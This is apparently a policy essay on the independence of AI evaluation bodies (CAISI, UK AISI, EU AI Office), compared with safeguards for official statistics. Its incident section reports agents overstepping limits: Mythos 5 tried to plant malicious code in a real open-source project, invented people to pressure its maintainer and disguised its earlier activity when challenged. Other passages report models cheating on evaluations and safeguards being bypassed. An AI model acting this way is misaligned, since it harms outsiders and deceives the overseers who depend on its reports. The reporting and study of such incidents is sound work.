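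NIST lists five new items from the centre since June. Three are the assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. CAISI found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding alongside its own tests, in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The paper comes from Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer.

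The other two items give advice and don't assess any model. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary steps, including notifying the government, for companies whose AI agents do things nobody told them to do during training or testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", how much better people perform a task with a model's help. Separately, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark made in partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

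None of the five is about a named American model. American models appear only for comparison, as in the GLM-5.2 table. The simplest explanation that reconciles the reports with the record is that the order applied to American models, or to leading models in general with an exception for Chinese ones. The administration may instead have relaxed a broader ban after Budd objected on 26 June, three weeks before the GLM-5.2 assessment came out. The government has not published the order, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, or whether the ban is still in force.

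The preference for foreign subjects also began before June. CAISI's DeepSeek reports of September 2025 and May 2026 covered Chinese models, as requested in the Action Plan. Assessments of American models on their own were more typical of the centre's first years. NIST's list still includes a pre-deployment test that the Safety Institute ran jointly with AISI.

Selective publication of this kind can distort the comparison between countries. Suppose CAISI tests five American and five Chinese models and finds serious weaknesses in two from each country. If it publishes only the Chinese results, the public learns only of the weaknesses in Chinese models. India's government created a similar problem when it withheld its jobs survey, but Indians knew that the survey existed. Nobody outside the US government and the companies knows how many reports on American models, if any, CAISI has finished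 since June.

The comparisons with American models in CAISI's reports on Chinese models reduce this problem a little. The GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, shows that Mythos Preview is far better than GLM-5.2 at building attacks. But CAISI chose the benchmarks to assess GLM-5.2, and it tested the American models' hacking abilities with some of their safeguards switched off. A report on Mythos Preview might have covered how easily a criminal could get past the safeguards that customers face.

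### What Budd and Khanna wanted

The two legislators who complained belong to different parties and asked for different things. Budd, a Republican, wrote to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser. He supported a role for the NSA but asked the two officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese products.

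Khanna was mainly concerned about the lack of tests for propaganda and censorship. CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek evaluation included such a test, but the GLM-5.2 assessment and the Kimi K3 report do not. The Action Plan tells CAISI to publish these evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the administration. Khanna asked Lutnick to say by 1 September whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and why it had been blocked from publishing assessments.

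His complaint is some evidence against the idea that CAISI publishes whatever makes Chinese AI look bad, since propaganda findings would have done that. The omission could have an innocent explanation, such as a small staff that had to test a new model in a few weeks and put hacking first. If CAISI had published a list of standard tests, it would have had to explain why it skipped one, and the omission would have been easier to interpret.

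### Security, coordination and influence

Press accounts give national security as the reason for the June order. A detailed report on a powerful model could show attackers which safeguard is weak and how to bypass it. That is a good reason to withhold working attacks, and perhaps to delay a report until the developer has fixed the weakness.

The risk of helping criminals is a weaker reason for withholding overall results. CAISI published hacking scores for three American models in July, so it evidently did not consider those scores dangerous. The same report said that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, had never refused a practical hacking task. If CAISI wanted to keep criminals from learning which tools would help them, it had the most reason to withhold that finding. The government may have judged that the warning would help defenders more than criminals, but a warning about an American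 model could help defenders too.

Access is a better reason to treat the two countries' models differently. American companies give CAISI their unreleased models voluntarily and may stop if the results embarrass them. Z.ai can't take back a model that CAISI has already downloaded. The effect on the public record is the same, though, because CAISI has to be careful about the companies that cooperate with it and can be frank only about the others.

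Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises an article in The Information, which said three senior CAISI officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the move. A Commerce official said Lutnick himself had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal. The Associated Press, citing two former officials, later described the arrangement as informal. It is therefore unclear who now approves the centre's tests and reports.

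Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. No evidence has emerged that anyone has changed a CAISI result. But the arrangement would make changing one easier, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice because the centre publishes no assessments of American models.

Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which would help it. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. During the summer, the government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, CAISI had only a marginal role in these decisions. It seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the company had to take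 it offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, but the outcome depended mostly on a contest among the President's advisers.

This is a serious argument, because evaluators are of little use if nobody consults them. But the White House could have asked CAISI for regular briefings and left NIST in charge of the tests and reports. Cairncross took part in the discussions about restricting Mythos, and under the reported plan he would also manage some of the people who measure how dangerous such models are.

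## Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office

AISI publishes far more about the weaknesses of American models than CAISI does. In September 2026, for example, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But AISI has no more legal protection than CAISI, and no law would prevent a minister from stopping such reports. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act gives the AI Office strong powers over AI companies, but few guarantees of independence.

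### A unit that ministers can reshape

At the end of November 2026, AISI's website described it as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That ministry may already have changed. The Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade jointly issued the AI minister's October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). British prime ministers can merge and split ministries without a new act of Parliament, and they decide which ministry AISI belongs to. The 2007 statistics act protects the Office for National Statistics from being moved in this way.

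No law specifies who appoints AISI's directors, how long they serve or what would justify dismissing them. Adam Beaumont was director in December 2025, and by November 2026 Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were running the institute. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), issued with the Prime Minister and the AI minister, announced that Leung would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. The advisory role should help AISI's warnings reach ministers quickly, but it also means that Leung helps to lead the body that measures the risks while advising on policies that depend on those measurements.

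Ministers can also change what AISI studies. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* included the effects of AI on individuals and society in the institute's early plans. On 14 February 2025 the institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security", and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Governments also choose which statistics to pay for, so this was not improper in itself. The change was smaller in practice than it sounded, because AISI has since published studies of political persuasion, of chatbots that flatter their users and of whether chatbots misinform voters.

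The government also sets AISI's budget, which is several times the size of CAISI's. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in a statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the institute has more than 100 technical specialists.

Kyle said in November 2024 that a planned bill would turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which a minister funds but does not run from day to day. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that two years later AISI still had no legal power to make companies share their models and relied on their goodwill. Narayan's October statement announced stronger cyber defences, a team to respond to major AI incidents and possible changes to a cyber security bill. His summary of the new measures did not include a statutory footing for AISI.

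A parliamentary committee published a report on AI safety in mid-November. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, writes that the Prime Minister then took up many of its principles. But changing AISI's legal position would take an act of Parliament.

### What AISI publishes, and when

AISI publishes evaluations of individual models, papers on testing methods, and software. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of evaluations. AISI's software includes Inspect, released in April 2024, which anyone can use to write and run tests on AI models. Outside researchers can therefore use the same tools to repeat tests whose questions are public.

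AISI has published some findings that cast doubt on its own measurements. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability. It also found that letting AI agents use more computing power raises their scores and changes how fast AI seems to be improving, so a rise in scores could come partly from a larger computing allowance. An evaluator trying to hide flaws in its measurements would probably not have drawn attention to either problem.

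AISI's work also provides a check on CAISI's. AISI found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. CAISI had estimated that GLM-5.2 was four months behind. Because the two bodies work together, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected bodies would be, but it makes it less likely that CAISI exaggerated the gap to please its government.

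AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes how staff write a plan before they receive a model from a developer. The plan covers the tests, the scoring rules, the form of the results and the headline statements they expect to make. Research directors and outside advisers can comment on it. This "preregistration" makes it harder for staff to choose a method after seeing which answer it gives, as World Bank staff did for China. But it leaves a gap, because staff settle the final prompts and settings only once they have the model.

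AISI aims to report its findings to the developer before the model's release. Its staff use code names for companies and tests, and only those who need the information can see it. The 2024 account does not say whether a developer may read a draft meant for the public or ask for changes. It also says the science is too young for AISI to certify any model as safe.

The publications that AISI listed up to late October 2026 include no release calendar or general revision policy. The timing of its reports has varied. AISI and its American counterpart published their pre-deployment test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after the model's release on 22 October 2024. For OpenAI's o1, the delay was 13 days. In November 2025 AISI summarised its tests of whether three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, would act against their users' intentions. *UK AISI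 Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) presented the methods and results for four models the following April. As with CAISI's reports, outsiders could not tell whether these delays were normal.

The public also can't tell how many results AISI has withheld. By October 2024 it had carried out "several" pre-deployment tests, but the first report on one in its list is dated 19 November. Its first published results, in May 2024, identified four models only by colour. Some secrecy is justified, because AISI's pre-deployment tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri report. But readers can't judge whether the published results are typical, as with CAISI.

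### The Prime Minister's early copy

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AISI had written to him the day before. He quoted two passages, and promised to publish the letter that afternoon. In one of the passages, AISI warned that companies were using AI to build their next models. At 3:14 p.m., Downing Street published *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), which set out his policy that humans must always control AI. It published AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) ten minutes later.

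This would have been a clear breach of good practice for an official statistic, because a politician had the letter a day early, chose which parts people heard first and published his own interpretation before the evidence. But the letter was advice, and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said from the start that the institute's research would inform policy. Governments often keep such advice private for years, so publishing it within a day was unusually open. But Burnham had a reason to publish the letter, because it supported what he wanted to announce, so the episode doesn't show what would happen to one that contradicted him.

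### A test that reached real people

AISI has been more open about a serious mistake of its own. Its *Incident Report* describes a test in which AI agents had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated computer network. The evaluators ran the test 122 times with seven models. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in ten of those runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

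Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project, an attack that can spread to everyone who installs the software. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

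On 28 July a general security alarm flagged data leaving AISI's systems through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute then informed GitHub, which hosts the project, and published its report on 4 August.

AISI admitted that it had deliberately given the agents open internet access and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was monitoring the test as it ran. In some runs, errors in the instructions made the task appear impossible to the agent unless it went beyond what was permitted. The evaluators had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and better checks on its tasks.

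Parts of the report present AISI more favourably than these admissions justify. It twice calls the test a "controlled evaluation", although the agents could reach the open internet and had been misbehaving for up to three days before anyone at AISI noticed. AISI would also have found it hard to keep the incident secret, since the maintainer and other GitHub users had seen some of the activity. Still, AISI published the number of runs and actions and named its own errors within a week, which is much more than it had to do.

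On 23 October, 87 days after the discovery, AISI (2026) published a longer investigation into why the model had behaved this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. During long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access, and separately asked it whether the attack was harmful and out of scope.

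With about four additions, Mythos 5 described the attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not, but it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and even 3% would be alarming when the target is a real person.

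Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and actions was clear in just three models. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often. Their disclosure of these limits makes the report more credible.

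The researchers work for AISI, however, and their report is mostly about the model's faults. AISI benefits if readers blame the model rather than the people who gave it internet access, although the researchers do say that a test must prevent harm however the model behaves. AISI also worked closely with Anthropic, which published its own assessment on the same day. The collaboration was reasonable because Anthropic knows how it trained the model, but it also gave the company time to prepare its account before the public saw AISI's.

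AISI has asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the incident independently. In August the two were still discussing the review's scope. When the US Bureau of Labor Statistics accidentally published inflation data early, an inspector general could audit its response without negotiating the scope with the bureau. AISI deserves credit for inviting a reviewer, but a less open institute could have chosen not to.

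### What the AI Office can demand

The EU AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, whether or not they cooperate willingly. These models can do many kinds of tasks and include the ones behind popular chatbots. The AI Act places the heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These providers must test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

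Under Article 91, the Commission can demand technical documents and any other information it needs to check whether a provider is complying. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model when that information is not enough or when the Office is investigating a systemic risk. The Office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

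If a company refuses access or withholds documents, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

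Model providers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The newest models, which are the most likely to have dangerous abilities, do not get this extra time.

A scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises the Office. Its members must be independent of AI providers, may not take instructions from anyone and must publish their interests. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Office a "qualified alert". The Office may then investigate but does not have to. India's statistical commission had a similar weakness, since it could approve the jobs survey but could not make the ministry publish it.

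### Eurostat's guarantees

Eurostat, like the AI Office, is part of the European Commission, but since 2015 the EU's statistics regulation has protected its director-general's independence. The director-general alone decides on Eurostat's methods and on the content and timing of its releases, and may not take instructions on statistical work from EU institutions or national governments. The Commission must follow a transparent procedure and use professional criteria when it appoints or dismisses the director-general. The director-general also appears before a European Parliament committee every year, and a separate advisory board reports on whether Eurostat follows the European Statistics Code of Practice.

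The head of the AI Office has none of these specific guarantees. EU staff rules forbid all Commission officials to take instructions from anyone outside the Commission. This should protect the Office from companies and national governments, but it does not cover instructions from the Office's superiors within the Commission.

| Protection | AISI | EU AI Office | Eurostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal of the head | No legal criteria | Ordinary Commission staff rules | Transparent procedure and professional criteria |
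| Control of methods | In practice, without a legal guarantee | Commission can set detailed rules for evaluations | Director-general alone decides |
| Release calendar | None | None | Published in advance |
| Limits on early access | No published rule for ministers | No specific rule for results | Published rules |
| Policy-neutral release | No specific rule | No specific rule | Required by the European code |
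| Published methods and revision policy | Many methods, but no general revision policy | No duty to publish evaluation results | Both |
| Power to collect data | None | Can demand documents and access to models | EU law obliges member states to supply data |

The Office's role as an enforcer justifies some of these differences. It can't announce the date of a result if that would warn a company about an investigation, and it has to let the company respond before publishing an accusation. Its files also contain trade secrets. Someone must be politically accountable for a decision to fine a company or withdraw its product. Companies can also challenge a fine at the Court of Justice of the European Union, which gives them some protection against unfair treatment.

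But companies will not complain if the Office is too lenient. Suppose its evaluators find that an American model fails a safety test while the Commission is negotiating tariffs with the United States. This is a realistic risk, because in 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A commissioner who wanted to avoid a dispute could ask for more tests, a softer threshold or a delay, and nobody outside the Commission and the company might ever find out.

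Eurostat checks a country's deficit, as it did in Greece, but other parts of the Commission and the member governments decide what to do about it. The AI Office could divide its work in the same way. Its chief evaluator could have the final say on tests and their results, while the Commission decided whether to impose a fine. The need for political control over penalties does not explain why the evaluator lacks that authority. Nor does it justify keeping results secret after a case has closed, apart from trade secrets and details that would help attackers.

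### The international network's guidance

AISI, CAISI and the EU belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and institutions that published joint guidance in July 2026. The guidance, *Best Practice*, is aimed at "third-party evaluators" (organisations that test other people's models) and does not bind the network's members, although it draws on their work.

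According to the document, evaluators should define what they are measuring, explain why they chose a test and report the uncertainty of the results. They should record the model's version, who hosted it, how much computing effort it used and whether its safeguards were on. They should report if a model seems to recognise that it is being tested. They should keep full logs of the model's answers and the settings they tried and rejected.

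One of its most useful rules is to try out prompts on some questions and calculate the final score on others. Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly, whichever of ten prompts the evaluators use. If they test each prompt on 25 questions, some prompts will score higher than others by chance, and the best score will average about 65% if the results are independent. Reporting that score would overstate the model's ability by about 15 points, whereas testing the chosen prompt on new questions would give a score of about 50%. The rule also makes it harder to favour a model on purpose by trying many settings and keeping the best result.

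The guidance covers only automatically scored tests and excludes many of the most politically sensitive ones, such as tests of safeguards and of agents that carry out long tasks. It defines preregistration in its glossary and describes it as good practice. In an earlier statement, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network asked evaluators to explain their methods well enough for others to reproduce the results, but left open what they should keep secret. The Kimi K3 assessment, which left out the American models' names, came out on the same day as AISI's report on the network's latest meeting.

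The July guidance contains no rules on independence from governments or developers. It does not cover who appoints evaluators, when they should publish, who may see the results first or whether a developer may ask for changes. A government could follow all the guidance's advice on testing and still keep an unwelcome result secret.

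## How the protections failed across the cases

In the cases so far, public measurements lost their value in seven ways. One was keeping an unwelcome result secret, as India did with its jobs survey. The table gives the clearest example of each of the seven.

| What went wrong | Case | Protection missing or ignored | How outsiders found out | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying | Argentina's inflation rate, 2007–2015 | Statisticians' control of methods; confidential price records | Staff protests, provincial indexes, supermarket prices | New government and managers; the IMF lifted its censure in 2016 |
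| Withholding | India's jobs survey, 2018–2019 | A fixed release date; power for the commission to publish | Two resignations and a leak | Publication after nearly six months; monthly bulletins since 2025 |
| Removing the head | US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), 2025 | Legal grounds for dismissal | The President announced it | New commissioner after a year, with no better protection |
| Punishing a correct result | Greece's deficit for 2009 | A clear law on who decides; a shield against prosecution | Public trials | Strasbourg ruling in 2023; the Supreme Court later annulled the conviction |
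| Pressure from the rated party | The World Bank's ranking of China, 2017 | A barrier between the raters and leaders who needed China's support | Employees reported it in 2020 | Corrected ranks; end of the series in 2021 |
| Political framing of a release | CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, 2025 | Separate publication of ministers' comments | Anyone could read it in the release | No new rule, though the GLM-5.2 summary quotes no minister |
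| Loss of quality without interference | Britain's Labour Force Survey, 2023 | Money for routine work; effective oversight of managers | The statistics office announced it | New leaders and more respondents; the replacement survey is unfinished |

In Argentina, India and at the World Bank, people inside the institution exposed the abuse, and several lost or gave up their posts. Repair usually took much longer than the damage. Argentina's government took over the price index in a few weeks, but reliable figures did not return until more than nine years later.

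### Would the missing rules have helped?

If US law had limited the grounds for dismissing the head of BLS, Erika McEntarfer would probably have kept her job, unless a court had held that the Constitution lets a president remove such officials at will. The same rule would have done little in Argentina, where the government took over the index by replacing a department head. It would not have helped Andreas Georgiou in Greece either, since he served his full term and was prosecuted for what he did during it.

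A law that clearly gave Georgiou the final say on the deficit figure would have removed the basis for his conviction. In Argentina, such a law would probably have made the takeover illegal without stopping it, because officials there had already sought price records that the law required the institute to keep confidential. At the World Bank, staff formally controlled the data but feared losing their jobs if they refused an order. Control of methods therefore offers little protection unless the people who exercise it are hard to dismiss. This protection was also tested in 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred its statisticians from adding noise to published data, although the Trust Regulation leaves the choice of methods to them.

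An announced release date would have exposed the delay to India's jobs survey sooner, but probably would not have ended it. The delay was public knowledge by the end of January 2019, and the government still waited another four months to publish the survey. In Argentina in 2026, the institute had announced a date for its new price index, and the economy minister openly cancelled it. A calendar would not have helped against Argentina's earlier falsification, because the false figures came out every month.

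Limits on early access have the best evidence behind them. After Britain's statistics office stopped showing its figures to ministers a day early, the pound almost stopped moving ahead of their release. The World Bank's investigators recommended a similar limit, which might have prevented the changes to China's data. But Chinese officials had been complaining about their rank for months, so the Bank's leaders might have found another way to help them. In India, such a limit would have changed nothing, because the ministry that withheld the survey had also produced it.

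A rule like Directive 3's would not have stopped Howard Lutnick's exaggerated claim about DeepSeek, but it would have given readers the evaluators' findings before he made it.

Published methods and revision records mostly help outsiders judge a figure after it appears. With detailed price series, outsiders might have detected Argentina's falsification much sooner, but they could not have found the World Bank's altered inputs by reading its published method. BLS's public record of its revisions made it easy to show that the accusation of rigging was baseless, but did not stop the President from dismissing McEntarfer.

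A legal duty to answer the Labour Force Survey would probably have raised its response rate, but Britain's statistics office would still have had too few interviewers because its managers had spent the money elsewhere. Rules against political interference could not have corrected that choice, since politicians did not make it.

### Stopping interference or revealing it

Ending early access and requiring grounds for dismissal can prevent an abuse by taking away information or a power that the abuser needs. Release calendars, revision policies and published methods leave the power in place but make its use visible. Some rules aim only at disclosure. For example, the e-GDDS, one of the IMF's data standards, encourages governments to disclose which officials see figures before release and to identify ministers' commentary, but it doesn't forbid either practice.

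Visibility can also prevent abuse if officials expect to suffer consequences. At the World Bank, exposure led to corrected rankings within six months and the end of the series nine months after that. In India, exposure changed nothing until after the election. The World Bank's leaders answered to a board, auditors and member governments, while India's ministers answered to a parliament in which they held a majority and to voters, who re-elected them. A rule that only reveals interference works only if someone else, such as a court, a legislature, a lender or the press, is able and willing to respond.

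### Economic growth seen from space

If those outside checks matter, governments that face fewer of them should exaggerate more. Luis Martinez (2022) tested this in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* by comparing countries' reported economic growth with satellite measurements of the growth in their night-time light. Richer places generally use more light, and a government can't easily falsify what a foreign satellite records.

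The method relies on an elasticity, which here means the percentage by which reported GDP rises when light rises by 1%. If all economies turn growth into light in the same way, then:

reported growth = (1 + exaggeration) × honest elasticity × growth in light

Suppose light grows by 10% in both a democracy and an autocracy. The democracy reports GDP growth of 3%, so its elasticity is 0.3. The autocracy reports 4.05%, an elasticity of 0.405. The second elasticity is 35% higher, which suggests that the autocracy exaggerated its growth by 35%. This test would not detect a government that overstated its GDP by the same proportion every year, because its growth rate would still be right.

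Martinez used data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and measured democracy with the Freedom in the World index. He estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. A Becker Friedman Institute summary of the study gives the example of a government that reports 2.7% growth when the true rate is 2%. After 21 years of such reports, official GDP would be about 15% too high.

Some press accounts made the effect sound larger. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018), citing an early version of the study, reported that authoritarian countries inflate "their official GDP figures" by 15% to 30% in a given year. The exaggeration applies to the growth rate, so in the example above, a government would overstate its GDP by about 0.7% in the first year.

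Martinez found that differences in economic structure and development did not account for the gap. Such differences might have led autocracies to produce less light for the same growth, for example, if they had more mines or fewer shops. The gap was also wider where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints. The most persuasive evidence comes from the components of GDP. Martinez told the University of Chicago Harris School in an interview that autocracies avoid inflating figures that others can check, such as international trade, which trading partners also record. The excess was concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which outsiders cannot easily verify. Differences in how countries use light would not explain this pattern.

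The satellite data have serious faults. Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson warn that most of the satellites were not designed for economists, and that the data are especially unreliable for comparisons over time, which Martinez needed. Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Illuminating the Global South*, corrected for three problems: sensors that cannot register extra light in very bright places, light that spills into neighbouring areas, and changes of satellite. Their corrected series predicted local development better than the raw one. Errors that affect all countries alike shouldn't create a gap between autocracies and democracies. But if autocracies grew mainly in city centres that were already too bright to measure, the satellites would have missed some of that growth, and honest figures would look exaggerated.

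### Political checks or statistical law?

The 35% estimate does not show what a statistics law would achieve. The index that Martinez used measures political freedom as a whole, not who appoints the chief statistician. An autocracy usually lacks independent courts, a strong opposition and a free press as well as an independent statistical office, and the study can't separate their effects.

The estimate is also relative to democracies, which exaggerate too. In a separate night-lights study, the economist Ho Fai Chan and co-authors found that overstating growth by about 1% in democracies was associated with a later 0.5% rise in the share of voters who intended to support the government. The result held after they accounted for differences in checks on executive power. Argentina was a democracy throughout the years when it published false inflation figures.

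One study did test the effect of statistical offices' independence directly. Briviba, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Governments manipulate official Statistics*, used night-time light to predict each country's GDP from 2013 to 2019, then looked for characteristics associated with a gap between the prediction and the official figure. Their main results showed no effect of the statistical office's independence. In one of their additional checks that measured light differently, countries with more independent offices understated their GDP less, but independence still had no clear link with overstatement.

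This is weak evidence that independence is useless. The independence scores covered only African countries, which left 161 observations in the main tests, often of the same country in different years. The scores also came in steps of 25 points out of 100, and Briviba and colleagues call them "not necessarily of reliable quality". The measure of manipulation is a bigger problem. The researchers compared a country's total GDP with its average brightness, so a large country with a lot of dark, empty land can seem to exaggerate its GDP. Some countries' official GDP was about twenty times the predicted value. No government could exaggerate that much unnoticed, so most of the gap must have other causes. Briviba and colleagues also caution against reading their results as cause and effect.

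Better data would not fully solve the problem, because countries that respect their statisticians also tend to pass laws that protect them. The World Bank compares statistical offices with central banks, most of which governments have made independent to keep politics out of monetary policy. A government that gives up control over its statistics in the same way was probably less inclined to falsify them to begin with, and might not have done so even without the law. Britain's 2017 change avoids much of this difficulty because researchers can compare the same figures in the same country before and after the rule changed, but it concerns only early access.

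### The cases nobody detected

All the cases in the table became public, so they can't show how often each kind of interference happens. Suppose governments interfere with 100 figures, falsifying 20 and choosing a defensible method for the other 80 because it gives a better number. If outsiders discover half of the falsifications and one in twenty of the method choices, they will know of ten falsifications and four method choices. Falsification will seem to be the main danger, although it made up only a fifth of the total.

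Even well-known scandals involved less falsification than their reputation suggests. Aragão and Linsi (2022), in *Many shades of wrong*, studied Argentina, Greece and Brazil through documents and interviews with insiders who had seen the manipulation. They rarely found officials publishing a number that no legitimate method could produce. More often, officials supplied a convenient guess when nobody knew the true figure, or switched to a method that gave a better result. Governments also changed the facts that went into a correct calculation. Brazil's government, for example, delayed payments it owed to state banks to make its deficit look smaller.

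The choice between legitimate methods can greatly change a statistic. Aragão and Linsi cite an extreme example from Denmark, where the value of foreign investment in unlisted companies ranged from 22% to 156% of GDP, depending on which internationally accepted method statisticians used. Someone could have picked the most convenient method without breaking any rule, and repeating the calculation would have revealed no error.

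The record is also missing the cases in which protections worked. A minister who asks for a more favorable number and is refused has no reason to tell anyone, and the statistician may prefer to forget it. Democracies have courts, journalists and opposition politicians who expose interference, so the number of democracies in the table does not mean that they interfere more.

### Where the AI evaluators fit

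CAISI's record already resembles three rows of the table. Lutnick's statement framed the DeepSeek results politically, the reported order of June 2026 is similar to India's withholding of its jobs survey, and two directors left within about three months. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls CAISI "an independent division of the Commerce Department", but no law makes it independent, so there was no legal protection for officials to ignore.

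There is no evidence that anyone has falsified a result at CAISI or at AISI, its British counterpart. This is fairly reassuring for CAISI's reports on Chinese models, because outsiders can download the models and AISI's tests gave similar results. It is much less reassuring for American models, because CAISI has published no assessments of them since the reported order.

Pressure from the rated companies is harder to assess. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the President's AI Action Plan. Outsiders don't know what changed, or whether a company is allowed to delay or edit a report. AISI hasn't explained how much say developers have over its public reports either. The EU AI Office gained the power to enforce its rules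 on model providers only in August 2026, too recently to have a useful record.

Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered, and none from CAISI. CAISI, which has far fewer staff, may have found nothing new. It may also have reported its findings privately, or the companies may have chosen not to mention them. A list of completed tests would help distinguish between these explanations, but CAISI has not published one.

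## Which protections carry over to AI evaluation

Two of the seven protections for official statistics suit AI evaluators almost unchanged: limits on dismissing the agency's head, and the separation of results from ministers' comments. Four need changes: control of methods, the release calendar, limits on early access, and published methods with a revision policy. The seventh combines a legal power to collect data with a promise of confidentiality. Evaluators need the power, but they can't promise to hide one company's result in an average.

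### Heads and methods

The case for protecting a chief statistician from dismissal applies equally to a chief evaluator. Laws could give the directors of CAISI and AISI fixed terms and list the grounds for ending them early, such as serious misconduct. These protections should also cover the people who run the tests, since Argentina's government took control of its price index by replacing a department head.

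AI evaluators have more conflicts of interest than most statisticians. Few people are qualified to evaluate advanced models, and many of them work for the companies that build them (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). A ban on former employees would therefore exclude much of the talent. Kalkar and colleagues instead support barring people from evaluating any company in which they or their close family own shares.

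Some conflicts are too serious for recusal to resolve. Matt Clifford, who chairs ARIA, a British public body that funds research, took a senior role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair. The chair of the House of Commons science committee asked the AI minister, in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether the government would ever consider a conflict too significant for recusal. The head of an AI evaluation body could not reasonably also hold a senior role at a leading developer, because there are so few of these companies that the head would have to stay out of much of the body's work.

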